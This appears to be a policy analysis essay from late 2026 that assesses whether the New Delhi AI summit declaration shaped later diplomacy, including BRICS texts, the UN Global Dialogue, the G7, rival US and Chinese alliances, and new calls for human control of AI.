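By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the New Delhi Declaration had led any government to change a law, a budget or a programme. Some of its wording reappeared in texts from BRICS, which India chairs this year. At the G7 summit in June and the UN's AI meeting in July, governments mostly ignored it. In November, the leaders of Britain, the United States and China were talking about human control of AI, a subject the declaration does not mention.

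### The case that it matters

India's state broadcaster, News On AIR, called the adoption of the declaration a "significant milestone" in global cooperation on AI. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* called it a diplomatic victory for India. This is fair as a judgement on Indian diplomacy, because the United States and China had not endorsed the same summit text since Bletchley. China did not endorse the Seoul text, and the United States did not endorse the one from Paris.

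A shared text can be useful later, since negotiators like to start from words that everyone has already accepted. Stuart Russell, the AI safety campaigner, made a similar argument when he told AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that "the most important thing is that there are any commitments at all." Brookings likewise suggests that the American endorsement shows some openness to voluntary cooperation.

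Others value the declaration for the countries that endorsed it. Konstantinos Komaitis, who wrote the DFRLab commentary, called it a necessary diplomatic step and a "broadly supported baseline of principles". He also thought India's emphasis on health, farming and education was a useful corrective to a debate about existential risk and corporate competition.

NDTV's *India's Opening*, an opinion piece from July, argues that the summit gave India influence over the UN's work on AI. But most of its evidence concerns India's digital identity, payment and translation systems, which India would have had without the declaration. The piece also credits the summit with turning attention to present-day harms, although the declaration names none.

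### The case that it does not

Komaitis, also a critic, wrote that "a summit declaration is only as good as its follow-through" and found no mechanism for follow-through in New Delhi. He wanted measurable indicators and transparency rules so that outsiders could tell whether governments were keeping to their principles.

Zuzanna Warso of Open Future and Nolan in *Fortune* objected that the declaration avoids the question of who controls AI. Nolan noted that the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's computing infrastructure for AI. She reported that the summit disappointed people who had hoped it would produce a coalition of middle powers to challenge this.

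The declaration's vagueness made it easy to endorse, but it also makes any influence hard to detect. To show influence, one would have to find a government that did something it would not have done otherwise, and such a case is difficult to identify because the text contains no specific requests. In July, for example, a British minister told the UN about a programme that supports 13 AI laboratories and AI tools in more than 40 African languages. The programme fits the declaration's aims well, but Britain started it before the New Delhi summit. The supporters' argument therefore depends mostly on whether governments have used the text since the summit.

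### The UN bodies it leaves out

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, and the declaration refers to neither.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. It has 40 members from all regions of the world. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies in the panel's first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

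The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society, but it cannot make rules. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second will be in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

Governments had designed these bodies to be the UN's main venues for the subject, which is why Komaitis feared that leaving them out would isolate the summits from the UN. Those at the summit must have known about both bodies, because the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, presented them in a speech there on 19 February, the date on the declaration (Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026)). At the leaders' plenary, Brazil argued that only the UN could provide an inclusive structure for governing AI (Digital Watch's *Leaders'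 Plenary*). But by then the declaration's wording had been settled for more than a week.

The two processes were less isolated than Komaitis feared. The co-chairs of the UN Dialogue held a consultation on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit, according to an Indian foreign ministry statement quoted in Prokerala's *MoS Kirti Vardhan Singh to lead Indian delegation at UN Global Dialogue* (2026). The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes how a network of civil society groups and researchers also sent submissions to the UN during and after the summit. The omission probably did the UN little harm, except that nobody can quote the declaration as proof that Washington supports the Dialogue.

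Komaitis also wanted governments in Geneva to confront enforcement, but the General Assembly had set up the Dialogue only for discussion and the exchange of experience. Its main product was a summary by the co-chairs. Experts at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised in August were mostly positive about Geneva, though some found the discussion abstract. They also pointed out that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. Still, the UN process has a fixed date for that session and a scientific panel with a three-year term, whereas the declaration provides for no follow-up.

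### Whose words did BRICS use?

The declaration's clearest trace is in the text that BRICS leaders adopted in New Delhi on 12 September 2026. The table compares the themes listed in the declaration's preamble (from India's Ministry of External Affairs) with a sentence on AI from the BRICS text (as quoted by Mint).

| AI summit declaration, February | BRICS leaders, September |
|---|---|
| "democratizing AI resources" | "enhancing accessibility of AI resources" |
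| "energy efficiency of AI systems" | "promoting energy efficiency of AI systems" |
| "use of AI in science" | "fostering AI Science and Innovation" |
| "trustworthiness of AI systems" | "developing trustworthy AI technologies" |
| "use of AI for economic growth and social good" | "leveraging AI for economic growth and social good" |
| "development of human capital" | none |
| "broadening access for social empowerment" | none |
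| none | "mitigating potential risks" |

Five of the seven themes reappear in the BRICS paragraph, some in almost the same words. BRICS leaders also congratulated India on the summit and expected it to help strengthen international cooperation on common priorities, according to The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026). This statement closely resembles a sentence in the New Delhi Declaration's conclusion. Whoever drafted the BRICS paragraph probably had the February text, or the summit's list of themes, to hand.

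This is better evidence of India's persistence than of its influence on others, because India chaired both meetings. But the other BRICS members accepted the wording, including South Africa, which had not endorsed the declaration.

BRICS leaders also wanted AI to be safe and inclusive and its potential risks to be mitigated, none of which is in the February text. The United States is not in BRICS, so the return of this language fits the view that India had no objection to it and that the wider group, or Washington in particular, is why it was left out in February. One later text can't settle that, since BRICS may have reused its own language.

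The BRICS leaders praised the summit, but accounts of their text do not mention the February declaration. They gave similar recognition to China's AI conference in Shanghai. Their firmest promise was to implement an earlier BRICS statement on the global governance of AI.

BRICS foreign ministers had prepared for this at their meeting in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May, which produced BRICS's *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document* (2026). The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports that the ministers also congratulated India and recognised Shanghai, and used similar language on access and safety.

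### Geneva in July

Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's minister at the UN Dialogue, mentioned the New Delhi summit but not the declaration. Business Standard's *India calls for inclusive, responsible AI governance at UN Global Dialogue* reports his claim that the summit had reflected three principles for governing AI: preserving human oversight, upholding human rights and preventing misuse. Speakers at the summit may well have expressed these principles, but the declaration includes none of them.

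The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a machine-generated transcript of the second day, covers 27 government speakers in the afternoon's ministerial session, 15 of whom represented endorsers of the declaration. Only Singh referred to the summit by name, and nobody mentioned the declaration.

Several endorsers named other texts as the foundations for governing AI. Germany's minister listed the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and a UN platform called AI for Good. The Netherlands and Rwanda had helped to lead working groups for the New Delhi summit, but the Dutch minister cited the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO, and Rwanda's cited the UN's Global Digital Compact and a declaration that 49 African countries had adopted in Kigali. Each speaker had only a few minutes, so a single omission means little, but none of the fifteen speeches cited the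 New Delhi declaration, which suggests that it had not become a standard reference.

Governments raised the declaration's priorities much more than they cited its text. Zimbabwe and Pakistan wanted a global fund for AI, and Uganda pointed out that Africa has less than 1% of the world's computing power for AI. None of the three had endorsed the declaration, and their requests were more specific than anything in it, so governments evidently did not need it to ask for access.

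The more than 1,500 written submissions to the Dialogue show the same preference. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues, while most other groups put safety first. India had correctly judged what many governments wanted to talk about, but this doesn't show that it changed their minds.

On development, the co-chairs' summary went a step beyond the declaration. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the summary stresses that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI, not just access to it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement from the summary, none of which mentions New Delhi. One is that governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the AI life cycle.

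### The G7, the G20 and the next summit

France invited India to the G7 summit in Évian in June as a partner country. The leaders' main text relevant to AI was about protecting children online, including by adapting chatbots to the user's age. They also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Tanner and colleagues survey that summer's AI diplomacy in detail and do not mention the New Delhi Declaration. But the G7 leaders' texts also left out the G7's own Hiroshima scheme for reporting by AI companies, so the declaration's absence from them is only weak evidence that it lacked influence.

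The G20 leaders have not yet provided a test. The United States chairs the group in 2026 and scheduled their summit for mid-December.

Switzerland's 2027 summit in Geneva will be a better test of the declaration's influence. In Seoul, ministers hoped for proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris. The New Delhi Declaration sets no such task for the Swiss. It also doesn't mention its predecessors, so Switzerland could easily omit New Delhi too.

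### Two powers, two clubs

The strongest argument for the declaration was that both the United States and China endorsed it, but within five months each was recruiting for its own group.

In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership at a meeting of the American-led Pax Silica group. The title is similar to NDTV's name for a separate agreement from the week of the New Delhi summit, the India-US AI Opportunity Partnership. If the June statement grew out of that agreement, India's deal with Washington attracted more governments within four months than the declaration has attracted since the summit.

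In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Tanner and colleagues quote anonymous experts who noted that no Western country had joined. Several worried that the two groups would deepen the division of the world into American and Chinese camps. The declaration did nothing to prevent this, though a text of its kind probably could not have.

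### Did earlier declarations achieve more?

Most of what still exists from the earlier summits came from decisions made alongside the declarations, not from the texts of the declarations.

| Result | How it came about | Role of the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Safety Institute | The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced it a week before Bletchley | None |
| The American institute | Vice President Kamala Harris announced it during the Bletchley summit | None |
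| The *International AI Safety Report* | Governments at Bletchley agreed on it in a separate statement | Indirect: the declaration supported shared research |
| The network of safety institutes | Leaders in Seoul set out the plan in their Statement of Intent | Direct |
| The Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies signed their own text in Seoul | None, though ministers planned parallel work on thresholds |

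The summits still mattered because they gave governments and companies a deadline and an audience for their announcements. Sunak had more reason to announce an institute that week because he was about to host a meeting on AI safety. The Bletchley Declaration also gave officials a public reason to spend money on frontier AI research.

The institutes lasted because they had staff and budgets. The Trump administration renamed the American one, but Brookings notes that it still convenes the international network. In May 2026, the American institute announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Germany told the Geneva meeting in July that it would set up a national institute to evaluate advanced AI.

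Komaitis also defends the New Delhi Declaration on the grounds that earlier summits weren't designed to produce binding standards either and concentrated on practical results. By that measure, the declaration's wording matters less than the projects launched around it. New Delhi's equivalents of the safety institutes are its two commons, which so far lack secure funding.

Even specific promises are not always kept. The commitments companies made in Seoul had clear content and a deadline, but some of the companies still did not publish the safety frameworks they had promised. Outsiders could at least identify the companies that had fallen short, which is not possible for endorsers of the New Delhi text.

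### Human control in November 2026

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Only beneficial use has a clear counterpart in the declaration, which Britain had endorsed nine months earlier.

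Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to China's account, the two countries would keep AI under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

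The declaration is a published text with 92 endorsers, which makes it more formal than the Manchester Compact, which is a proposal, or the understanding in Shenzhen, which rests on what officials said about it. But the November statements concern a particular danger, and observers could tell if a government broke a rule requiring a human to take part in every military decision.

Developing countries have therefore kept to the declaration's priorities much more than its most powerful endorsers have. BRICS leaders and many speakers in Geneva still put access and capacity first. Britain, the United States and China have not renounced those aims, and a government can want both cheap computing power and human control of AI. But within a year their leaders returned to questions of human control, which the New Delhi text had left out.

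If Burnham's officials want agreed language on human oversight for their compact, the New Delhi Declaration has none. They would have to use the earlier Seoul statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU wrote about AI systems that evade human oversight. Neither the United States under Trump nor China has endorsed that statement.
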